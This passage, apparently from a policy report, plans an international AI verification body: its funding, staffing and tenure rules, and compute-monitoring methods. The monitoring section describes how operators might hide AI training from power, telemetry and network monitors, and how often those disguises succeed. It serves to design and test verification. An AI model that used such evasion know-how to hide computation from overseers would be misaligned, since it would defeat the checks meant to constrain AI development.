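Voluntary gifts are quicker and can pay for things that some members would not support. The EU has given the test-ban commission more than €36 million since 2006 for monitoring, inspection equipment and training, according to its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026). But this is little more than 1 percent of the money available to the commission, and donors can stop giving without breaking a promise. Gifts are best for extras such as training courses for poorer members, because a body that paid its analysts from gifts would have to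 please its donors every year.

Some members contribute equipment, software or people instead of cash. The United States has donated releases of the software it is developing for its own national data centre, and the commission is building its new analysis system on them. Host countries also pay to run the network's auxiliary seismic stations. In 2024 these stations delivered 84 percent of their expected data, compared with 88 percent for the primary seismic stations, whose upkeep the commission supports. Host funding has therefore worked tolerably well on average, although a few stations may be badly neglected.

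A member of an AI body could lend it time on a public supercomputer, and might want the loan to count towards its dues. The appendix to the CTBTO resolution left open a similar arrangement for monitoring and inspection costs. A government with idle chips would be tempted to overvalue them. Members could prevent this by crediting the loan at the lowest market rent for similar chips, and only for hours that the body's staff had requested.

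The IAEA's founders used a start-up loan. The annex to the agency's Statute, as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, let the preparatory commission borrow from the UN and left the future agency to repay it. If the loan was too small, governments could advance more. This worked for a commission that expected a successor within a year or so. An AI body might never have a successor, so its members would have to guarantee the loan themselves. The UN is also a less likely lender now. In August 2026 the United States owed it about $5 billion and planned to pay $850 million, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

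The last tool is a capital fund, which keeps money for equipment apart from yearly running costs. The test-ban commission spent $23.5 million from its Capital Investment Fund in 2025. A separate fund prevents managers from using equipment money to cover a shortfall in salaries, and allows a purchase to take longer than one budget year. The commission's members also let it keep $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus from 2022–23, and most of the money it kept went to station upkeep. An AI body's financial rules could let it keep unspent money from the start, because trials will often slip into the next year.

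### The payment problems of 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025 the commission had collected 84.3 percent of the dollars and 83.5 percent of the euros it had billed for the year, down from 95.4 and 93.4 percent a year earlier. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists 104 states that had paid in full and 20, including the United States, that had paid in part. The remaining 63 signatories had paid nothing. Most of the money had arrived even though more than two fifths of the signatories were behind. The commission's finances therefore depend much more on which states pay than on how many do.

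The lists don't include amounts, but the totals allow a rough estimate of the minimum the United States paid. About $22 million was missing, counting each euro as a dollar. The US share of the budget was 22 percent in 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At that share, the United States would have owed about $31 million for 2025, so it would have paid at least a quarter of its bill even if it owed all the missing money.

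The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's bill in full and 27 in part. The United States was on neither list. China and Russia had paid in part, but they may have been paying in instalments, since both had paid their 2025 bills in full by the end of that year. In May the EU had urged all signatories "without exception" to pay what they owed and invited the secretariat to share its contingency plans in case they did not.

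The OPCW was in deeper trouble. On 23 November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that it was in a "precarious situation", with a quarter of its €83 million budget missing. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the main cause was missing American payments. Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the shortage threatened work to destroy banned munitions in Syria.

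By October the United States had paid only about 20 percent of its 2026 dues to the OPCW, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's summary of a Washington Post report. If the US share of the OPCW's budget is also about 22 percent, the unpaid dues equal almost 18 percent of the budget. That would explain roughly 70 percent of the gap, with other members responsible for the rest.

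Good work does not seem to protect an organization from funding cuts. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had identified the two affected agencies as directly advancing US national security. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the halt in US funding endangers work to find and destroy chemical weapons, just as Syria's new government is making progress in clearing up what the old one left behind.

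Unpaid dues are not a new problem. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States lost its vote in the CTBTO commission in May 2007 because it owed $38 million in dues going back to 2002. Officials in Vienna feared that other countries would follow its example. The United States later resumed paying, so the penalty may have helped, but it did not prevent years of arrears.

Congress has also restricted how the commission may use American money. Section 1279E of the defence authorization act for 2018 limits the US contribution except for funds related to the International Monitoring System, the test ban's network of stations and laboratories. The Arms Control Association wrote in *Final NDAA Restricts CTBTO Funding* that the law might make little difference to the total available for the network but would send an unhelpful signal. The restriction was still law in June 2026, when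 a member of Congress proposed repealing it (Foster 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

The commission can manage a restriction like this if only one large member imposes it, because it can spend American money on stations and use other members' dues for inspections and administration. If several large payers would fund only stations, there would soon be too little left for everything else. An AI body would face the same pressure, since a government can more easily defend paying for a chip monitor than for lawyers or auditors. Its financial rules could prohibit conditions on assessed contributions and allow them only on gifts, although no such rule can bind a national parliament.

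### A budget for 100 staff

The test-ban commission had 340 staff in July 2025, and its budget, including equipment and station costs, was about $410,000 per person. At that ratio, an interim AI body with 100 staff would need about $41 million a year.

The ratio is only a starting point, because the two bodies would spend money on different things. The table below builds a budget item by item. All prices and quantities are assumptions, chosen to show which costs matter most.

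| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 70 people at $250,000 each, including pensions and allowances | $17.5 million |
| Other staff | 30 people at $150,000 each | $4.5 million |
| Compute for evaluations | 500 rented AI chips, running all year at $2.50 an hour each | $11 million |
| Test sites | Two sites at $3 million each for monitors, installation and repairs | $6 million |
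| Training and travel | Inspection exercises and site visits | $2 million |
| Offices and services | Rent, computer security, translation, legal work and audit | $5 million |
| Insurance | Cover for leaks of operators' data | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **$47 million** |

This comes to $0.47 million per person, about 15 percent more than in Vienna. The body would also need start-up capital to buy chips, because engineers have to open some to check for tampering, and no cloud company will rent out hardware on those terms. A set of 256 chips, at $50,000 each including installation, would add about $13 million and bring the first-year cost to roughly $60 million.

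Compute is the least certain item. If evaluations needed 5,000 chips instead of 500, renting them would cost $110 million, more than twice the total budget in the table. Members could guard against this by approving a yearly limit on chip-hours and letting staff decide which tests to run within it. They would have to review the limit often, because a test that is adequate for one generation of models may be too small for the next.

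Salaries are the next largest risk. An allowance of $250,000 per engineer is generous by the standards of international organizations but far below what leading AI developers pay, so the body would probably have to borrow some specialists from governments. Test sites could cost less than the table's estimate, because the operator would already have paid for the building and the chips. They could also cost more if the operator wanted compensation for idle chips.

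Governments already spend sums of this size on AI testing at home. The Australian institute's A$29.9 million over four years comes to about US$5 million a year. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had about £66 million a year, a little under US$90 million. An interim body shared by 30 states would cost around half what Britain alone was spending on its institute. The institutes spend their money on model testing and research, while the interim body would also have to install monitors and train inspectors. It would make little sense for the body to pay again for evaluation tools that an institute was willing to lend.

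### If a member owing 22 percent stops paying

A member that owes 22 percent of the $47 million budget is due to pay $10.3 million. If it pays nothing, the body cannot spread the cut evenly, because staff have contracts, the office has a lease, and dropping the insurance would leave operators unprotected. These items come to $28 million, so the cut would fall on the remaining $19 million for compute, test sites, training and travel, reducing it by about 54 percent. More than half of the technical work would stop, but an observer might not notice because the office would still be fully staffed.

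China's share on the UN scale is about 20 percent. If the United States and China both stopped paying, the shortfall would reach $19.7 million, slightly more than the budget for trials and evaluations.

If a member that paid 22 percent of the budget stopped paying, the other members' bills would have to rise by 28 percent to make up the loss. Few governments would accept that, and some might resent covering for a richer state. A cash reserve equal to a quarter of the yearly budget, about $12 million, would cover the missing payment for a little over a year. Under the test-ban rule, a non-payer loses its vote after roughly the same period.

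A lower cap on members' shares would reduce the damage. If no member paid more than 15 percent, the largest possible loss from any one member would be about $7 million. But other states would have to pay more from the beginning, and some supporters might decide the body was too expensive.

The safest arrangement is for members to pay in advance. Three years of the budget in the table would cost $141 million, close to the CTBTO commission's budget for a single year. If members put the whole sum into a fund before work began, none of them could use late payment to influence a test or a report. Governments that can promise money only one year at a time could instead pay their first year in full and give the body a reserve. If a large member refused both options, it would show that it wanted the power to stop the work, and the other members would know this before anyone had hired staff.

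The body should also publish how much each member owes. The test-ban commission updates its payment lists at least weekly, but a state that has paid 95 percent of its bill appears on the same list as one that has paid 5 percent. Publishing the amounts would show this difference and give other members earlier warning.

### Money from companies

AI developers and cloud companies could easily pay for all of this, and some might offer to. Their money could buy larger evaluations, more test sites and salaries that attract experienced engineers. A developer could also give the body free use of its chips, which would remove the most unpredictable item from the budget.

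A body funded by AI developers would be checking its own donors. A company that gave $10 million a year would have about as much influence as the member that pays 22 percent of the budget, and could stop giving after one unwelcome measurement without losing a vote or breaking a treaty. Staff would know who paid their salaries, so the company could influence them without making a threat. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust measurements from a body that depended on American developers, and the same would be true of American officials if the money were Chinese. A gift from a foundation that owns shares in a developer would raise similar concerns.

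Another problem with free compute is that a developer running the body's tests on its own machines may be able to see the questions, and could train its next model to pass them. Renting from a cloud company only partly solves this, because several of the largest also develop AI models. Public supercomputers are a better choice for the most sensitive tests.

A levy set by formula would remove the company's choice. Suppose operators in the member states had 10 million advanced AI chips and governments wanted them to pay the full $47 million. The charge would be $4.70 per chip per year, so the 100,000-chip site in the earlier examples would owe $470,000 a year, less than the assumed price of ten new chips. At that rate, an operator would save very little by hiding chips.

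Governments would have to collect the levy under their own laws, since an interim body has no power to tax. Making the inspected party pay has precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention charges states that have chemical weapons for verifying that the weapons are destroyed, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses.

If the formula charged a fixed rate per chip, the body would earn more as companies installed more chips, and would lose income if a treaty limited them. Its staff would have a financial interest in the outcome of the negotiations. Members could avoid this by setting the total budget first and using chip counts only to divide the bill.

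Even a well-designed levy would leave the body dependent on the few companies that own a large share of the chips. They could not cut their payments individually, but they could lobby legislatures to repeal the levy or challenge it in court. Member states would also need time to pass the necessary laws, so a levy could not pay for the first trials.

States should therefore pay for the staff, the reserve and the evaluations through assessed contributions, at least at first. A levy could later cover the cost of monitoring test sites, if governments collected it and promised to make up any shortfall. Companies could still bear their own costs when they host a trial, such as electricity and their engineers' time, as long as the body published what each one provided. The body should not be allowed to accept direct gifts from any company it might have to check, even when it badly needs the money.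 The temptation will be greatest when a large member has just stopped paying.

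## Hiring, secondment and limits on length of service

Nearly half of the $47 million would go on salaries. Before an interim body advertises its first post, members have to decide how long staff may stay and whether governments can lend it people. They also need rules for engineers who would be checking their former employers. Members can learn a lot from the older commissions about service limits and secondment, but much less about conflicts of interest with industry.

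### Who works in Vienna

The CTBTO commission had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025, according to CTBTO, so about half of the 187 signatories had a national working there. Of these staff, 227 were professionals, the specialists and managers whom international organizations recruit worldwide. Most of the others were general service staff, who do clerical and support work and are usually hired locally.

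By the end of the year, CTBTO had 221 professionals and directors on fixed-term contracts. The data centre employed 88 of them, almost twice as many as the monitoring network, which had 47 in Vienna but relies on host countries to run its stations from day to day. The inspection division employed 25. Almost 39 percent of the professionals came from North America and Western Europe, and 7 percent from the Middle East and South Asia.

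The vacancy rate at the nuclear test-ban treaty's preparatory commission averaged less than 5 percent in 2025. An AI body should not count on matching this, because companies compete more for AI experts than for experts in detecting nuclear tests.

### The seven-year limit

Neither the CTBTO commission nor the OPCW offers permanent contracts, and both generally limit professional staff to seven years. *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題* (阿部, 2007), a Japanese legal study, traces the commission's limit to an order its executive secretary issued in July 1999. A first contract would normally last three years, with up to two more of two years each. Both organizations exempted locally hired staff, and the OPCW also exempted its language staff.

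OPCW members wanted to stop employees from abusing renewals, prevent a bureaucracy from forming and make sure that qualified people were always available. Governments also have a national interest in turnover, since one person who holds a post for thirty years keeps it closed to every other country. In 2023, for example, some delegations objected to rehiring former OPCW staff because it might put under-represented regions at a further disadvantage (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023, *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*). In its job notices, the CTBTO commission links its limit on service to staff rotation and the transfer of knowledge, although the limit only creates the need for that transfer and does not make it easier.

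The OPCW's director-general opposed the seven-year limit in 1999, arguing that it would make the organization less competent, cause many people to leave at once and raise the cost of hiring and training. The director-general proposed nine years, with extensions where unavoidable, but members chose seven. They then took until March 2003 to agree that the seven years should be counted from July 1999. They also decided that one seventh of the staff subject to the limit should leave each year from 2003, so some people had to go before their seven years were up. The OPCW was soon replacing 40 to 50 people a year, and its personnel office handled twice as much work in 2003 as in 2002.

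### What the tribunal decided

Employees of international organizations usually cannot sue their employers in national courts, because the organizations have immunity. Many instead take disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears cases from dozens of organizations.

One complaint came from an employee who had joined the CTBTO commission in March 1997, two weeks after its secretariat opened. In March 2003 the employee learned that their current contract, which ran until April 2004, would be their last. The tribunal accepted that the commission could limit length of service and count years worked before the 1999 order. But it held that such a limit binds an employee only if the contract contains or mentions it, and this employee's contract did not. In February 2004 the tribunal cancelled the decision for this reason and because the commission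 had not followed a fair procedure. It left the executive secretary to decide how long an extension to give.

Six OPCW employees, five of whom had joined as inspectors, lost a similar case a year later. The OPCW had renewed their contracts after adopting the limit, so the limit was already one of their terms of employment. The tribunal added that people on fixed-term contracts have no right to renewal. Abe (阿部) doubts that this settles the matter, because staff had worked without any cap on renewals until members fixed a starting date for the limit, and counting their earlier years arguably took something away from them.

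The Law Office of Laurence C. Fauth (2005) describes five more OPCW judgments, four of which went against the employee. The fifth employee won because a personnel record gave a starting date more than seven months too early. The OPCW had to pay a year's salary, less the employee's other earnings, plus €25,000 in damages and costs.

Most of these disputes arose because the two organizations settled their rules after hiring people. An interim AI body could avoid them by writing the limit on length of service, and the date it runs from, into its staff rules and every contract before the first engineer starts.

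### Exceptions at the IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA is more flexible. Under the policy the law office described in 2005, professional staff, including inspectors, normally serve a "tour" of up to seven years. They can start a new tour by winning an unrelated post in another division, and the agency can also grant long-term contracts. Only a long-term contract lets experienced inspectors continue as inspectors after their tour ends, since a new tour moves them to different work.

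Flexible rules also cause disputes. IAEA managers assured one employee of a long-term contract, but the agency then offered only one more year. When the employee won a post in another division, the agency refused to treat it as a new tour. The tribunal awarded the employee three years' pay and benefits, plus €20,000 in damages and costs. Fauth (2011) reports in *Semi-Annual Review, International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 104th Session* that a later complaint about the agency's policy failed.

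The OPCW has gradually loosened its seven-year limit on service, beginning with its inspectors. In 2003 members let the director-general keep some staff beyond seven years, but only until 2009. In a 2011 OPCW decision, they kept an exception for inspectors of weapons destruction until April 2016 and called it a "one-time measure". Members considered the limit again in OPCW (2019) and OPCW (2022), both times citing the need to maintain expertise. The OPCW notice *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* offered a two-year post open only to former inspectors.

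Exceptions for other specialists followed. The director-general can keep up to ten people at a time for up to three extra years (OPCW, 2023). Former staff can also compete for up to 20 posts, normally after three years away (OPCW, 2025). They can return only once, for up to seven more years, and members will review the arrangement in 2027. Together, the two measures cover at most 30 posts, so the limit still applies to most professionals.

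### Turnover and lost knowledge

The number of people an organization must replace each year is roughly the number of posts divided by the average length of stay. If all 227 professionals in Vienna stayed exactly seven years, about 32 would leave each year. Some leave earlier, and an average stay of five years would raise the figure to about 45. The OPCW's experience fits this formula, since about 350 of its staff were under the limit and one seventh of 350 is 50.

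With 32 departures a year, the commission would have to fill each post within about four months to keep vacancies among professionals below 5 percent. Even then, if a newcomer needs a year to learn the job, one professional in seven would still be learning it at any given time.

These losses add up when preparation lasts for decades. Over thirty years, a strict seven-year limit would replace the whole professional staff four times. The CTBTO commission held a large field exercise for on-site inspections in 2014 and planned the next for 2026, in Namibia. Under a strict limit, every professional who worked for the commission during the 2014 exercise would have left by the end of 2021. The organizers of the 2026 exercise would have had to learn from written reports, former colleagues and experts in national governments.

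There is little direct evidence that this turnover has done harm. In 2023 OPCW members acknowledged that the limit might make the secretariat less effective, and Gordon and Ward Neiman found that the vast majority of delegations supported modest changes. The repeated exceptions for inspectors also suggest that governments found them hard to replace. But none of this shows that an inspection went wrong because an experienced person had left, and the CTBTO commission's network detected all six North Korean tests while the limit applied.

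Part of the explanation may be that the limit does not apply to national experts. Dahlman, for example, led the commission's working group on verification for ten years, longer than any employee under a strict limit could have stayed. Such long service preserves knowledge, but it also gives more influence to governments that can afford to send the same expert year after year.

### Four ways to find staff

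An interim body could hire people directly or borrow them. In a secondment, a government lends an employee to the organization for a fixed period. With a cost-free expert, the government or institute that sent the expert keeps paying the salary. The CTBTO commission receives some experts this way.

For short assignments, an organization can keep a roster of candidates who have already passed a selection. Applicants for a short-term post in the CTBTO's inspection division had two weeks to respond, and suitable candidates could be placed on a roster for two years (CTBTO, 2025). A notice for a longer finance post included the same option (CTBTO, 2026).

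The ratings in the table are judgments about how each method would work for an AI body.

| Method | Cost to the body | Loyalty | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Full salary, pension and recruitment | Strongest; the body decides on pay and renewal | Moderate; a later employer may want what the person knows |
| Secondment | Often a full salary, though the home government may share it | Divided; the home government controls the next job | High if that government wants site data |
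| Cost-free expert | Little beyond a desk and equipment | Weakest; someone else pays the salary | High, so access should be narrow |
| Short-term hire from a roster | Only the weeks worked | Depends on the person's main employer | High if that employer develops AI |

CTBTO's *Staff Regulations and Rules* (2023) require all staff to swear "not to seek or accept instructions" from any government or other outside authority, and allow them to accept gifts from private sources only in exceptional cases. An AI body should require the same oath from everyone who sees an operator's data, including unpaid experts. But the oath offers limited protection when a person's next promotion depends on a ministry in their home country.

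### Pay and skills that date quickly

OPCW's 2026 notice *Director, Verification (D-2)* estimated the pay for one of the organization's most senior technical jobs at $15,952 a month, or about $191,000 a year. Staff of international organizations often pay no national income tax on their salaries, and the CTBTO commission refunds the tax if a government charges it, so the gap with private pay is smaller than it looks. The gap is still large because leading AI developers can also offer shares that may be worth more than the salary.

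If the interim body spent $600,000 a year on each of its 70 technical staff to compete with AI developers, instead of the $250,000 in the budget, its costs would rise by $24.5 million, or about half. Members are unlikely to agree to this, and a developer could respond by raising its own offer. The body would do better to recruit engineers who want a few years of unusual public work and expect to return to higher-paid jobs afterwards.

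Short stays also suit a technology that changes quickly. If AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, a seven-year limit spans three to fourteen cycles. The knowledge of an engineer hired to monitor one generation of chips could be out of date well before the limit. Experience in negotiating access or preserving evidence stays useful much longer, so the same limit for all staff would make little sense.

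With a three-year limit on service, the body would have to replace about 23 of its 70 technical staff each year, compared with 10 under a seven-year limit. If each replacement took six months to find, the three-year limit would leave a sixth of the technical posts empty at any time.

A mixed system would be easier to run. About 25 people could form a core with contracts of up to ten years, and 45 specialists could serve for three. The body would then replace 17 or 18 people a year. The core would need to include the people who run inspections, protect data and keep records of past trials. Their contracts should end early if members close the body. States would have reason to worry that the core might become the career bureaucracy they were trying to prevent. Filling each vacant core post by open competition, and barring candidates from the previous holder's country, would reduce that risk.

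### Staff who come from AI companies and go back

An engineer who joins from an AI developer may own its shares, have friends there and hope to return. These ties could bias checks of the developer, and equally of its rivals, because a harsh report on a rival might benefit the old employer. The body should therefore require technical staff to sell shares in any company it might check, and to give up shares they have not yet received. It should also bar them from work on a former employer for two years. That restriction could make teams hard to assemble. If 30 of the 70 technical staff had recently worked for the same developer, only 40 could take part in checking it.

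An inspector who hopes to work for a company later may go easy on it. A cooling-off period, during which former staff may not work for companies they have checked, would help. A year would be safer than six months, but it would deter applicants whose skills lose value quickly. The body could pay former staff while they wait. If nine people a year needed six months' pay at the budgeted rate, this would cost about $1.1 million, a little over 2 percent of the budget.

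An international organization may find it hard to enforce such a ban against someone who has already left. Enforcing a rule against operators is easier, since each signs an agreement before a pilot begins. The agreement could require the operator to wait until the cooling-off period is over before hiring anyone who has worked on its site. The duty to keep secrets would have to last longer than that period.

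Nationality may restrict the choice of staff even more than past employment does. Governments usually give security clearances only to their own citizens. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, so an American operator might need a licence before a Chinese engineer could see part of its system. The United States and China might each refuse to admit the other's nationals at all.

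If only Americans handled data from American sites and only Chinese staff handled data from Chinese sites, other members would have little reason to trust the results. An AI body would therefore need enough engineers from third countries to staff a full team for either country. It could also limit what inspectors need to see, since a chip count or a power reading reveals less than a chip design.

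### Borrowing from the AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes could supply trained people sooner than an open competition could. Their staff already work for government pay. After two years with the interim body, they would go home knowing how international verification works, which would help their governments prepare for it.

However, the institutes cannot provide most of the workforce. Their network did not include China in 2024, so a body that relied on them would begin with people mostly from the United States and its partners. Small institutes also have few people to spare, and Australia's might manage only one or two. A government that stopped paying its dues could also recall its experts, so the body would lose money and skills together.

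Members could limit these risks by capping any one country's share of technical staff at 15 percent, about ten of the 70. Borrowed experts should not lead a check on a company from their own country, and their home institutes should have no right to ask them for site data. Direct hires should hold all core posts and at least one place on every team, so a trial could continue if a government called its people home.

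## Building and testing compute monitoring

Engineers recruited by an interim body would have to turn laboratory instruments into monitors with readings accepted by rival governments. The CTBTO commission has done this for nuclear tests, and its International Monitoring System shows how long the work takes and where it stalls.

### How the test-ban network grew

Each station starts with a site survey, because a seismometer beside a busy road would record mostly traffic. Engineers then install the instruments and connect them to Vienna through a closed network of satellite, land and broadband links that covers more than 100 countries and territories. The commission certifies the station once it meets the technical specifications, and the station then stays in provisional operation.

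Maintenance lasts much longer than construction. The CTBTO reports that contracts support the local operators of 170 certified stations and gas-detection systems. Seismic and low-frequency sound stations need calibration every year, and the laboratories that analyse radioactive samples take an annual proficiency test.

By 30 June 2025 the commission had installed 301 of the 321 stations and certified 292, but it had certified only 26 of the 40 planned systems for detecting radioactive noble gases. In 2024 the share of data available from certified stations was about 98 percent for low-frequency sound, 96 percent for radioactive particles, 88 percent for primary seismic stations, 87 percent for noble gases, 85 percent for underwater sound and 84 percent for auxiliary seismic stations.

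At 88 percent availability, a station loses about 45 days of data a year. The seismic network can tolerate this because neighbouring stations record the same earthquake or explosion, but a monitor inside a data centre has no neighbouring instrument to record what it misses. In 45 unmonitored days, the 100,000-chip site from the earlier examples could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 16 percent of the illustrative cap of 10²⁷. An AI monitor would therefore need higher availability than most of the seismic network achieves, or a backup instrument at the same site.

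The last stations are hard to finish mainly because of politics. The treaty specifies where each station goes, so the commission cannot build in a more willing country instead. The CTBTO mentions just one new station certification since mid-2023. It credits political agreements and outreach for recent progress in states where there had been little or none, and expects more certifications in the coming years. An AI programme should likewise expect quick growth among willing hosts, followed by a long wait for the rest.

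### What an AI monitor would measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing was what the operator said it was and checking that no large-scale computing went undeclared. The second check covers both spare capacity at known data centres and undisclosed data centres.

The paper describes six layers of evidence. Three are technical and use security features inside AI chips, external network taps, and external sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until there is much more research, including pilots and tests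 by hostile experts.

The table compares five technical methods. It draws partly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature.

| Method | What a cheater would have to hide | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Unregistered chips, or a chip's true location | Near-term | Gives no information about what a chip is doing |
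| Power and heat | The electrical pattern of training | Coarse checks possible now; training detection still experimental | Some innocent work looks like training |
| Network monitoring | Data moving into, out of or around the site | Parts on sale; full systems in development | Has to cover almost every connection |
| Logs with sample recomputation | False or missing entries | Early pilots | Needs a secure place to re-run the work |
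| Hardware attestation | Tampering with the chip or its secret key | Years of development | Depends on trust in the chip's design and manufacture |

**Registries and location checks.** A registry gives every advanced chip an identity number and records its location from factory to disposal. Inspectors can then visit a site, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A chip can also help prove its own location by answering a coded message from a reference server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different directions narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret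 key and uses it elsewhere.

**Power and heat.** Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. At a declared site, the verifier can use a meter on the power supply to look for the electrical pattern that training produces. The verifier can own the meter, which has no access to the model or its data. This method has the most published test results, which the next part describes.

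**Network monitoring.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between a cluster of chips and the outside world. The device computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of all the traffic. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later questions a period, the operator has to produce data that match the fingerprints from that time. The operator can also watch everything the device sends to the verifier, so neither side has to trust the other's processor.

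The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to carry off the results of secret work, but it would not directly prevent the work. The design also assumes that someone is guarding the building against hidden connections. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that network taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. Much of the hardware already exists, since stock exchanges use fast taps to timestamp trades. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says it is still uncertain whether taps can work on the much denser connections between chips.

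Another option is to limit traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. The chips could send text to users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Limiting traffic works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of this training consists of running the model, so it looks like ordinary use.

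**Logs with sample recomputation.** The operator records what each group of chips did and gives the verifier fingerprints of the records. The verifier picks a random sample, and a secure facility re-runs that work to check whether the results match. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes such a facility, which would report only in a format both sides had agreed on beforehand.

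The sample can be small if the cheating is extensive. If 1 percent of the entries are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Results can differ slightly between honest runs of the same AI program, so the two sides have to agree on how close a match must be.

An operator can use logs to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. With the chips in the earlier examples, a run at the cap would take about 690 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If the operator can account for 95 percent of them, the remainder is about 6 percent of what the run would need.

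**Hardware attestation.** A chip can sign a report about the software it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. Some commercial chips already do this to reassure cloud customers. Protecting the key from a government that owns the chip and can take it apart is much harder. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that could enforce or record limits would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. An interim body could help write the specifications, but its first trials would have to use chips that companies already own.

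### What the 2026 experiments found

During training, a chip processes a batch of examples, calculates how to adjust the model and then applies the adjustment. A chip that is only using a model to answer queries skips the last two steps, so the current it draws is different.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip widely used for AI. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A statistical classifier sorted the recordings into training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

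Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. They tested the classifier on each method after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training disguised by three of the methods, and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the step that adjusts the model raised the fourth result to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the models for which the slowdown was measured.

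A verifier may not be able to predict how an operator will cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests a monitor that is built only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU with a small model. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The result is strong for this set-up, but all 188 episodes used the same type of disguise, and one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate.

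Kimpson also showed how such a monitor can fail. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor may sound an alarm almost constantly, so the failure is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. A verifier can test for this by running known training and checking whether the alarm sounds. Some corrupted monitors still caught undisguised training but missed disguised training, so the test has to include both.

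Chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect training in 1,404 runs across nine types of chip. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of non-training runs. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest unfamiliar disguises. The method covers more hardware than the clamp-on sensor, but it fails if the operator can forge the readings.

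Sensors on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single power meter on a whole facility could detect training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The resulting rise and fall in power can drift over time, so the detector tracks it. In simulations, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without training. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

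The strongest disguise in the study hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the detector caught 87 percent of these runs over a full day. In small experiments, training a model equally well took nearly twice as much computing with the disguise. But all the power data were simulated, and energy storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the power signal. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the work at a real site with many chips but did not yet have the equipment.

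Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an operator can vary the energy each operation uses so widely that a power reading alone sets almost no useful limit on hidden work. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to about 6 percent of the machine's capacity at best, so power meters and recomputation are more useful together than separately. If the 6 percent figure held for the 100,000-chip site at its full rated speed, up to 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations a year could escape notice, and six such sites could together exceed the cap within a year.

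When Ansari wrote in April 2026, no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. By November, several studies did. This pace supports the forecast in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed the hardware. But the best results come from single chips and simulations, and an interim body would have to test whether they hold in a working data centre.

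### From the laboratory to provisional operation

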